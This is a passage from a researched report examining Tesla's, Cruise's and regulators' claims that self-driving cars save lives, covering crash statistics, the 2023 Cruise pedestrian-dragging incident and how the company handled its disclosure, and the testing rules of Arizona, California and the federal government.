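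Musk wrote in the same plan that Tesla called Autopilot "beta" partly to reduce complacency, and that it would drop the label once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average US vehicle. Nextgov pointed to a video with nearly two million views in which a driver going 75 mph said you didn't really need to keep your hands on the wheel. It warned that unless Tesla published its data, the phrase "when used correctly" could become a "get-out-of-jail-free card," since the company could dismiss any crash as incorrect use.

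The Williston crash shows what typical use could look like. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a truck turned left across the highway and the Tesla went under its trailer at 74 mph. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect crossing traffic, and the car did not slow down. NHTSA calculated that an attentive driver could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds, but the Tesla's driver did not brake or steer.

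On that trip he had driven for 37 minutes with the automation on, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, about 1 percent of that time. That doesn't prove he was looking elsewhere, because a person can watch the road with his hands in his lap. The board held that a hand on the wheel is also poor evidence of attention, so Tesla's method of checking on drivers was ineffective.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop attending to the road for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Tesla's software let him use Autopilot on that highway even though it was not a limited-access road.

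Tesla responded to this kind of criticism by saying it had told drivers what to do. Its manual listed Autopilot's limits, drivers had to accept an agreement before they could use automatic steering, and the car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel each time they turned it on. In September 2016, Tesla also changed the timing of the warnings and began locking drivers who ignored them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The NTSB acknowledged the changes but noted that drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

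The lives-saved argument helps Tesla least on the question of road restrictions. Delaying Autopilot might have led to more deaths on motorways, if it was safer there. But Tesla told people not to use it on other roads, so by its own account blocking it there could not have caused any deaths. Tesla left the choice to the driver, although the car could already identify the type of road from GPS and map data and the restriction would not have needed new hardware.

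### The 40 percent figure

For two years Tesla had a government statistic that was much better than Musk's. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation without finding a defect. Its closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), compared the rates of crashes serious enough to set off an airbag before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot. The rate had fallen by almost 40 percent, from 1.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles, according to Electrek, and Musk tweeted the result.

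NHTSA explained in a footnote that it had counted all the miles the cars drove before and after Autosteer was installed, whether or not Autopilot was on. Even a correct calculation would therefore have shown only that the cars crashed less after Autosteer was installed. Tesla had also been improving other features, such as automatic braking, over the same period.

NHTSA's calculation was probably wrong. Quality Control Systems Corporation reanalysed the agency's data in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). Autocar's *Tesla safety rating labelled implausible* reports that NHTSA had used mileage data for only 14,791 of the 43,781 cars. Counting crashes without all the miles driven inflated the rate before Autosteer, which made the later rate look like an improvement. Among the cars with complete records, the crash rate rose 59 percent, from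 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles, according to Autocar Professional's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*.

Tesla objected that this result covered only 5,714 cars. The small sample is a fair reason not to believe that Autosteer made Teslas 59 percent more dangerous, since a few thousand cars with unusually complete records may not be typical. But the objection does not make the 40 percent figure more reliable. NHTSA said it was reviewing the report.

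### Two recalls and a verdict

NHTSA became more critical of Autopilot after a series of Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. It opened a new investigation in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. The agency had concluded that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The NTSB had reached a similar conclusion six years earlier. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but sent the cars a software update with more alerts. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because updated cars were still crashing.

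Tesla had already recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 over Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver assistance system, which also handles city streets. NHTSA had found that the software could break traffic laws at junctions. Musk objected to the word "recall" because Tesla repaired the faults with an over-the-air update, and owners didn't have to take their cars anywhere.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages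 against the company.

Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. It also repeated the lives-saved argument, calling the verdict a setback for automotive safety and for the industry's work on life-saving technology. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia made a similar argument in July 2026, when they asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to about $130 million, three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards hold back innovation that benefits society.

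The jury did not have to decide whether Autopilot saves lives overall. A product can prevent more deaths than it causes and still have a fault that its maker should have fixed, and the overall benefit does not justify that fault to the family of someone it killed.

### Seven times fewer collisions

Tesla now makes its safety case with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which had covered 6.4 billion miles by late 2025. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla claims "7x fewer major and minor collisions" and, a few lines away, reminds owners that they must actively supervise the car. By June 2026, Tesla was claiming that the system was ten times safer than humans, and senators were asking for proof, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026).

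Koopman, the self-driving safety engineer, examined the November 2025 version of the figures. On highways, Tesla reported one major collision every 8.9 million miles with Full Self-Driving on and one every 1.5 million miles for the average American vehicle, a ratio of 5.9. But the average American vehicle is more than 12 years old. Teslas with modern safety features had one every 5 million miles when a person was driving, so turning the software on improved the figure by a factor of about 1.8.

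Tesla's own later figures are consistent with this. Tesla's *Article 39*, which also covers its testing in Europe, reports that major collision rates were 40 to 69 percent lower with the software on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, a reduction by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. That would still be an excellent result if it held up, and it is odd that Tesla advertises the weaker comparison.

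Koopman doubted that even the smaller improvement would hold up, because drivers choose when to switch the software on. They may use it on easy roads in good weather and take over when the sun is in the cameras, and any crash that follows then counts against the human. Tesla attributes a collision to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. The worst crashes can destroy the equipment that would have reported them. Tesla also publishes no separate count of deaths, the outcome the lives-saved argument is about. Koopman concluded that the published figures couldn't show whether the software was safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

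Tesla defends the comparison within its own fleet as the most direct one available, since the same equipment records crashes whether or not the software is on. It accepts that its estimate for the average American vehicle rests on assumptions that may push the figure up or down. Some of them work against Tesla by making human drivers look safer than they are, because people don't report many of their crashes to the police. Tesla says the five-second limit gives a driver time to notice a hazard and take control. It still calls the improvement "clear and undeniable."

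Using the same equipment in every Tesla addresses the criticism that the national average includes older cars, but not the criticism that drivers choose to use the software on easier miles. Tesla could address this by comparing driving with the software on and off on the same roads at the same times of day.

A Senate letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office, warned that misleading statistics could encourage drivers to rely on the software too much. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but a customer who believes the car drives ten times more safely than he does has little reason to supervise it.

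### The crash reports

Federal crash reports offer a partial check on Tesla's figures. Carmakers must report serious crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA. Tesla's reports for July 2026 covered a record 236 crashes, four of them fatal, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla's record month*. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in the filings that November. Tesla withholds many details from the public as confidential business information, so outsiders often can't tell what the software did. Koopman says no other company redacts as much.

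A rising crash count doesn't show that the software is getting worse, since customers are also driving more miles with it. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to Tesla, calculates that crashes have grown faster than miles. One reason may be that city streets made up 42 percent of the system's miles in Tesla's October 2026 report, up from 36 percent a year earlier. If so, the shift toward city streets now makes Tesla's record look worse, just as motorway miles once made it look better.

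A report also doesn't mean that the software caused the crash. On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Officials first said the driver had been using Autopilot, and NHTSA added the case to the nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes it had opened since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The NTSB then found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

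NHTSA's broadest inquiry into Full Self-Driving began in October 2025 and covers about 2.88 million cars. The agency opened it after cars using the system ran red lights and drove into oncoming lanes, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). NHTSA has also been investigating whether Tesla reports its crashes properly. Koopman notes that in the Benavides case, Tesla claimed not to have a crash report that the car had sent it.

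### Robotaxis without monitors

Tesla was more careful when it operated the cars itself. In June 2025 it began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the front seat of each car as a safety monitor. Tesla did not act as though its statistics for Full Self-Driving showed how safe the software was alone. They could not show this, because they describe a car with a person watching it.

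Tesla slowly began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. Seven months after Musk announced the change, the creator of a website that tracks the cars told The Verge that the Austin service finally seemed to be running without monitors (IT之家, 2026, *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行*). On September 3, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven a million miles unsupervised, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

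Motorhead counted 19 robotaxi crashes with monitors on board and 24 without. It stressed that driverless crashes had jumped from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but driverless mileage grew faster. By Tesla's mileage figures, the driverless cars crashed about once every 42,000 miles up to the end of July and once every 108,000 miles in August and September, when they drove about 1.6 million miles. Their crash rate therefore fell by more than half. This is weak evidence of improvement, because there were only 24 crashes and some may have been scrapes or other drivers' fault. The cars have also driven far too little to show anything about deaths.

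Tesla also uses remote operators. In five of the 43 crashes, a remote operator was steering the car. In four of those, the car had stopped or could not proceed, and the operator took over and hit something. A cautious system should stop when it is uncertain, so the operators were probably at fault. Tesla still reported all five crashes to NHTSA with its automated system as "verified engaged", so anyone who counts crashes by that entry will attribute them to the software.

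## What did Cruise's safety claims have to do with its 2023 collapse?

Tesla cited lives saved to defend a product it was already selling, but Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, needed California's permission to expand. In 2023, Cruise based its public case on a comparison with human drivers. It won permission in August but lost its permit to run driverless cars in October, three weeks after one of them dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street and Cruise's staff failed to tell the state about the dragging.

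### The campaign for a permit

Cruise began running driverless cars in San Francisco in 2021, and by February 2023 they had covered a million miles. In April, Cruise published *Cruise's Safety Record Over 1 Million Driverless Miles*, with a section headed "Our Mission Is Urgent." It listed nearly 46,000 American road deaths in 2022 and 1.3 million worldwide, and compared the worldwide toll with that of COVID-19. According to Cruise, RAND had projected that cars 10 percent safer than the average driver could prevent 600,000 American deaths over 35 years, and Cruise appeared to be "on track to far exceed this projected safety benefit."

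A low crash rate alone can't put a company on track to save as many lives as RAND projected, because those projections depend mainly on how many people use the cars. Cruise had taken 15 months to drive a million miles, a distance Americans collectively drive in about ten seconds.

In June a Cruise spokesperson said in a release from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) that self-driving cars "can and will save lives." GM, which owned about 79 percent of Cruise, had told investors in its annual report for 2022 that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible" because of the cars' potential to save lives, reshape cities and cut emissions. The report also called safety "the gating metric." The law firm Quinn Emanuel quoted that passage in the report of its investigation of Cruise, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

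The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether robotaxi companies may charge for rides, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether they may drive without a person in the car. In July 2023, when the CPUC was about to vote on letting Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, Cruise ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times and others in several local papers, headlined "Humans are terrible drivers." The advertisement said that 42,795 Americans had been killed on the roads the year before, and that Cruise's cars had been the main contributor in 92 percent fewer collisions. Posky's *Cruise Ad Insults Human Drivers, Gets Criticized* reports that it also described the cars as "designed to save lives."

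### How Cruise compared its cars with people

Cruise had a good reason to reject the usual human baseline, which understates how often people crash. It divides all the miles Americans drove in 2021 by all the collisions they reported, which gives one collision per 515,000 miles, or about one every 45 years for a typical driver. But drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, the calculation counts each collision once though most involve more than one vehicle, and cities have more crashes per mile than rural highways.

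Cruise worked with transportation researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech to collect data on 5.6 million miles of driving by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Those drivers had a collision at least once every 20,000 miles. Cruise's sensors can detect the tap of a hand, so the company tried to count only those of its own cars' contacts that the study would have picked up in a human-driven car.

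How safe Cruise's cars looked depended heavily on the baseline. Cruise listed 36 collisions in its million driverless miles, or one every 28,000 miles. Its cars would look about 18 times worse than human drivers based on the national figure, but they had 54 percent fewer collisions than the ride-hail drivers, and 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

The ride-hail comparison is much fairer, and luck probably doesn't explain the 54 percent difference. If Cruise's calculation included all 36 of its collisions, the human rate works out to about 78 per million miles, and a fleet with that rate would almost never have only 36 collisions in a million miles. But Cruise concluded that it had beaten "the average human driver in San Francisco" after studying only ride-hail drivers, who drive for a living and often stop at the kerb. The 92 percent figure in the advertisement is weaker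 still, because Cruise's own staff judged which party had contributed more to each collision.

Cruise's crash figures are not evidence about deaths, though its advertisement put the two side by side. The United States has about one road death per 91 million miles driven, so average human drivers would probably have covered Cruise's million miles without killing anyone. Even cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had about a 90 percent chance of doing the same. RAND's test called for 275 million miles. Cruise acknowledged that its record was "in the early stages of gaining the statistical power" that comes with more miles, but still called the results compelling evidence.

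The list of collisions also contained no information about what a moving Cruise car would do after it hit someone, a gap that turned out to matter more. Five of the 36 collisions involved pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside vehicles, and in all five the Cruise car was standing still.

### The objections, and the vote

Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA in the late 1970s, called it unscrupulous to use road deaths for "self-promotion of an unproven and unsafe product" (Dnistran, 2023, *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism*). She called Cruise's claims neither convincing nor credible, and pointed to city officials' reports that robotaxis had hampered firefighters, disrupted police work and blocked junctions.

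Claybrook's word "unproven" was right about deaths, but "unsafe" went beyond her evidence, since Cruise's collision record was the best information available and it looked good. Her point about firefighters stands, because a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine can lead to a death without being in a collision, and Cruise's comparison would not count that death. In a letter to the Washington Post, Claybrook agreed that 40,000 deaths a year were a national crisis. She argued for concentrating on technology that already reduces crashes, such as automatic emergency braking, and welcomed self-driving cars once they were ready.

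Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety engineer, argued in *AV Safety and the False Dilemma Fallacy* (2023) that Cruise's advertisement presented a false choice between human drivers who kill people and immature robotaxis that don't drink but make other mistakes. He wanted companies to say in advance which measures they would use to show that their cars were no worse than human drivers, so that they could not pick the favorable ones afterwards.

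The CPUC approved the expansion on August 10 and gave Waymo the same permission that day, so the advertisement probably did not decide the vote. About a week later, Cruise's cars had two serious crashes within hours of each other, one of them with a fire truck, and the DMV told the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated (Lee, 2023, *Are self-driving cars already safer than human drivers?*).

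### Twenty feet

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman walked into a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets against the signal. She crossed a driverless Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. Its driver fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what the software did. The software tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan struck her, then only intermittently. She landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car began to brake a quarter of a second before impact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

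That conclusion is open to some doubt. Luu, a programmer who published detailed notes on the investigation, pointed out that Cruise redacted the vehicle data behind the stopping-distance calculation. A retired self-driving executive told Luu that most people who saw a pedestrian hit in the next lane would stop, and Luu guessed they would at least slow down.

The car was clearly at fault for what happened next. Its laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software had lost track of her position, so it registered a side collision. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but the software didn't recognize this because of an error in Cruise's map. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.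 It stopped after about 20 feet because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Cruise had programmed the car to travel as far as 100 feet in search of a place to pull over.

Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have kept driving without checking. The crash was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian, in more than five million miles of driving. Uber's software had also lost track of a person's movement in Tempe, but Uber's car failed before the impact, while Cruise's most serious failure came afterwards.

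### What Cruise left out

That night the Fire Department announced that it had rescued a woman from beneath an autonomous vehicle and did not mention the Nissan. Early news stories blamed Cruise for the crash. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had video of the Nissan hitting her, and its executives tried to correct the story. One wrote to another that the company was "under siege." As far as Quinn Emanuel could establish, no one in the discussion knew about the dragging when they issued a statement. The table follows the firm's timeline for the next day.

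| October 3 | What people at Cruise did |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer told a Slack channel with 77 members that the car had driven on after stopping, and said he believed the woman was under it |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 staff joined a crisis meeting that discussed the movement |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to change the public statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff briefed NHTSA and did not mention the dragging |
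| 11:30 a.m. | Staff briefed the DMV and the highway patrol and did not mention it |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers presented their analysis to senior leaders and raised the question of grounding the fleet |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sent NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise filed a written report with NHTSA that left out the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City officials watched the full video several times, noticed the movement and asked about it |

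Cruise planned to play the 45-second video in each briefing and answer questions. The engineer who played it was working from home on a poor internet connection, and the video froze or went blank. NHTSA's officials did not see the end. The DMV's officials later said Cruise had never shown them the end, but most of the Cruise staff present believed it had.

Cruise staff knew the dragging mattered. In the meeting to prepare for NHTSA, a deputy general counsel called it the "Biggest issue candidly." According to Luu's notes, she wrote after the DMV briefing that her bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved." Nobody at Cruise called the regulators back to tell them. Other employees recalled a colleague saying they were lucky the DMV hadn't asked.

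Cruise told reporters less than it told regulators. Into the afternoon, its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come "to a complete stop immediately", which senior members of the team already knew was wrong. The staff also showed them a video that ended at the moment of impact. One employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner." Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, after a city politician described it, and Cruise declined to comment.

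### The law firm's findings

Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel on October 25, the day after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. They investigated how Cruise described a crash. Cruise's safety processes were outside their assignment, so the result is much narrower than the NTSB's work on Uber.

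Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's leaders had been "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the crash. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what the company owed the government and the public. More than 200 people joined the virtual war room, with nobody clearly in charge. Different staff went to different briefings, and some first learned of the dragging by watching the video alongside the officials. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging wrote the report to NHTSA.

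The lawyers did not find that anyone had meant to deceive regulators. Their best evidence is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that same afternoon and showed it to city officials, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to hide something from the DMV. This is persuasive about the briefings, but it doesn't excuse Cruise for knowingly leaving reporters with a false account, which the lawyers themselves called inappropriate.

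The firm was also working for the two companies it was investigating, and some people who might have known more declined to talk. One was a remote operator who, according to Cruise's notes, had seen the car pulling over or had seen and heard "the bumps." Still, the published report contains much that embarrassed the two companies. Luu thought much of the behaviour the report condemned was normal at technology companies, and perhaps more open than at most of them.

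### The end of the robotaxi business

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 because it found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise, by leaving out the dragging, had made their safety harder for the state to judge. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere. Hull and Welch (2023) reported that Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, was still telling analysts that, according to the data, Cruise's cars crashed much less often than people did. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and updated it so that a car would stay put after a crash like this one.

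Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November 2023. In December the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations.

Cruise's fines were small. It faced up to $1.5 million from the CPUC and offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024), and they settled for $112,500 in June 2024. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million that September for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid $500,000 under an agreement with the Justice Department that let it avoid prosecution.

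That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, which the lawyers had limited to the evidence they had reviewed by January. A company may admit to something to settle a case, and the admission doesn't show what any particular employee intended. Still, "no intent to mislead" should no longer be treated as settled.

In January 2024, Cruise wrote in its response to the investigation that reducing the more than 40,000 deaths a year on US roads "is what motivates our work." That December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion, and moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

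### Did belief in saving lives cause the omission?

Vogt seems to have believed in the mission. On the morning of the suspension, he appealed personally to the DMV's director, saying he had been committed to improving driver safety since he was 13. He also asked whether the state really wanted to suspend a permit over a "human led accident."

The comparison with human drivers, which Cruise had advertised all year, also appears in private messages from October 3. At 6:25 a.m. the chief operating officer, Gil West, told Vogt and other leaders that the car had moved one or two car lengths after the crash. Vogt suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which "might be quite powerful." West said it would probably never have hit the woman. Vogt's first response to news about his own car's behaviour was therefore to suggest a way to show that it drove better than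 a person, though he may not yet have understood what the movement meant, because West's message did not mention that the woman was under the car.

In the second, more serious exchange, engineers asked that afternoon whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and West decided that the evidence did not justify grounding it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case." This is the clearest instance at any of the four companies of managers setting aside a specific warning because of a good overall record. It is still not quite the lives-saved argument, because neither man is on record as saying that a pause would lead to more deaths.

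The "delay costs lives" argument would not have been a good reason to keep Cruise's cars on the road before the 2023 suspension. Even if the fleet had driven a million miles in the three weeks before it and killed no one, it would have prevented only about a hundredth of a death compared with human drivers. A short pause to repair the software need not have delayed the mass use of the cars either. A good average safety record can also hide a particular danger. The Intercept's *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children* (2023) reported from internal materials that the company had kept its cars on the streets despite that problem.

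The evidence suggests that Cruise left the dragging out of its accounts of the crash for reasons other than its safety claims. The executives' messages that night are about headlines, enemies and blame, and none of those that Quinn Emanuel published mentions the lives the cars would save. Cruise also had a great deal at stake. It had lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, according to Hetzner (2023), in *GM boss Mary Barra's high-tech bet unraveling after Kyle Vogt departs*, and the DMV's director was due at its offices on October 3 to discuss a larger fleet. Poor management explains why Cruise sent people who didn't know about the dragging to brief officials, and the wish to avoid more bad headlines explains why those who did know kept it from reporters. Any company that had been wrongly blamed for a crash might have behaved the same way without believing that its product saved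 lives.

The safety claims probably did more to worsen the consequences of the omission than to cause it. Cruise had asked California to trust crash figures that its own staff had compiled and classified. After the DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, it had little reason to trust Cruise's other claims.

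## Did the argument loosen the rules for road testing?

California could suspend Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 because it had made the company apply for them. Arizona never asked Uber to apply for a permit. Arizona's officials mostly talked about jobs, so the lives-saved argument probably doesn't explain the difference. The argument had more influence in Washington, where federal officials cited road deaths when they introduced their policy and then relied on voluntary guidance.

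NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states regulate drivers and the use of public roads. A test car fits this division badly because the software and the safety driver share the driving. When Uber was testing in Tempe, no federal standard covered automated driving systems or required automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking. That left the states to decide how carefully companies had to test.

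### Arizona opens its roads

Three weeks after Doug Ducey became governor of Arizona in January 2015, he learned that a state regulator was planning a sting on Uber and Lyft drivers, whose services were operating illegally. Ducey fired the regulator and shut down the regulator's agency, according to the New York Times article *How Arizona became a driverless car utopia* (2017). Executives from both companies phoned to thank him, and two months later Uber announced a 300-employee support centre in Phoenix.

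That August, Ducey signed Executive Order 2015-09, which allowed companies to test self-driving cars with or without a person inside, as long as someone could direct the car if necessary. They did not have to apply. Ducey also told the state to remove "unnecessary regulations and hurdles," according to Yuma News Now. He appointed an oversight committee to advise on how best to advance testing, and it met twice in two years. It did not review a crash in March 2017 that left one of Uber's test cars on its side in Tempe. (Police blamed the other driver.)

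Ducey did mention safety. SAFE, an energy policy group that praised the order, quoted its emphasis on innovation, economic growth "and most importantly, public safety." But when he announced the committee, he spoke of staying competitive and listed new jobs, university research and more transport options before "social and public safety benefits," according to *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee*, from the state's transportation department (ADOT).

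The clearest argument from an Arizona agency that self-driving cars would save lives came more than a year after the order. In *Autonomous vehicles are in Arizona, and ADOT is on board*, on the Arizona Department of Transportation's website, Wegner (2016) wrote that the cars could "virtually eliminate crashes", which were killing about 35,000 Americans a year and had killed 891 people in Arizona in 2015.

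### Uber leaves California

California adopted its first testing rules in September 2014. To get a permit from the DMV, a company must train its safety drivers and test its cars in controlled conditions. It must then report crashes and, once a year, disengagements.

In December 2016 Uber began testing its Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars fell outside the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle because they always had a safety driver, according to Fortune (2016). The DMV revoked the cars' registrations about a week later, and Uber stopped. Less than a year after relying entirely on the safety driver to justify skipping the permit, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

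Uber's executives called Ducey, who told them Arizona would not hassle them. He said publicly, "California may not want you, but we do," as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Arizona Became Self-Driving Proving Ground Before Uber's Deadly Crash*. ADOT's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) listed the absence of "special permits or licensing" among the things that made the state ideal. Within days Uber loaded its cars onto trucks bound for Tempe. Ducey later thanked California's governor as "my partner in growing the Arizona economy."

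California's permit rule barely delayed Uber because the company could move to another state so quickly. This weakens the claim that state permits cause deaths by delaying the technology. Uber's ability to move also means that a strict state can't protect people in a lenient one.

California's permit rules might not have saved Elaine Herzberg, because Uber, on paper, already trained its safety drivers and required them to watch the road, and California let companies test with one person in the car. Pennsylvania came closer to addressing what went wrong. In July 2018 its transportation department published guidance, strongly influenced by the Tempe crash, that asked companies testing above 25 mph to put either two people in the car or one with enhanced training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and reviewers asked each for more information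 before granting one.

### The 2018 order

Ducey signed a second order, 2018-04, on March 1, 2018, seventeen days before the crash. A company testing with nobody in the car now had to send ADOT a written statement, within 60 days of starting, that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a safe condition if its system failed, and was registered and insured. ADOT had no process for checking whether the statements were true. A company with a person in the car only had to obey existing law. Uber always had someone in the car, so it submitted no statement.

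This arrangement makes sense only if the person in the car is a reliable safeguard, which automation complacency makes doubtful.

In 2017, ADOT's director, John Halikowski, defended the state's approach by saying officials shouldn't prescribe rules "when we really don't know how the equipment will perform." That uncertainty is a fair reason not to write a technical standard, but it doesn't justify failing to ask a company how it will protect people during testing. Uber had no formal safety plan and would have struggled to answer.

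Arizona would probably have opened its roads without the claim that the cars would save lives. Ducey had already protected ride-hailing and lifted restrictions on medical testing for companies like Theranos, the blood-testing firm. He campaigned on business and innovation, and he wanted to beat California. The prospect of fewer deaths made the policy easier to defend, but judging from the record, it played little part in the decision.

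### Why disengagement reports can reward riskier testing

California publishes disengagement figures, so a company looks better when it reports fewer disengagements. It can lower the number by improving its software, but there are quicker ways. The NTSB, citing a 2019 paper by Phil Koopman and a co-author, pointed out that a company can change the threshold at which its system gives up control.

Suppose a car hands control back to its safety driver whenever it fails to identify an object ahead for half a second. If engineers raise the limit to two seconds, the car will have fewer disengagements, even though it identifies objects no better than before. At 45 mph, the speed at which Uber's Volvo approached Herzberg, it would also travel almost 100 feet farther before warning the driver.

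Disengagement figures make careful companies look worse. A company that lets any of several independent checks switch the software off will report more disengagements than one that relies on a single check. Carmakers, who had an interest in publishing less, rightly complained that the figures gave a misleading impression of safety.

California's officials chose this measure out of caution, but companies could improve their numbers by being less cautious. The lives-saved argument had nothing to do with this flaw.

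### Federal guidance

On September 20, 2016, the US Department of Transportation published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, subtitled "Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety." On its web page for the policy, the department cited more than 30,000 deaths a year and the 94 percent figure, and asked how many lives self-driving cars might save. In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview*, it promised to bring "lifesaving technologies" to the roads safely while giving innovators the space they needed. The next year, NHTSA (2017) told Pennsylvania's legislature that the cars might substantially reduce or even eliminate deaths from human error.

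NHTSA planned to ask companies for a safety self-assessment, a report on how they were handling risks. The reports would be voluntary, though the agency said it might later make them mandatory. Instead, its second policy, in September 2017, kept the reports voluntary and said they were not subject to NHTSA's approval. It listed twelve safety areas with little detail on how to meet them, and only "encouraged" companies to consider whether monitoring the attention of the person in the driver's seat was reasonable and appropriate. A third version in October 2018 kept the same approach. By the time the NTSB finished its Tempe report, 16 companies had sent NHTSA an assessment, while 62 held testing permits in California.

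NHTSA had good reasons not to write a full standard for self-driving cars. There was no accepted way to measure their safety, and a standard based on early prototypes might have become outdated. The NTSB agreed that writing a standard for finished cars was difficult, but thought rules for road testing were attainable because NHTSA's twelve areas already provided the basis. Technical difficulty therefore can't fully explain why the reports stayed voluntary. Officials were also reluctant to slow the industry, and their documents cited both saving lives and encouraging innovation as reasons for it to move quickly. The argument probably influenced federal policy more than it influenced any decision Uber made about its test cars, though we can't know how reluctant officials would have been without it.

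### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB named ADOT's weak oversight as a factor in Herzberg's death and criticized Arizona for not strengthening it afterwards. Ducey had suspended Uber's testing and created an institute to study the technology, but any other company could still test as Uber had.

The board criticized NHTSA almost as harshly. In comments on the 2018 policy, it had rejected the idea that companies could demonstrate safety by testing on public roads, and wanted them to define "safe" before they started. When the board met in November 2019 to adopt its report, Jennifer Homendy, then a member and later its chair, read NHTSA's mission statement, which begins with saving lives, and said the agency had put technology ahead of that mission.

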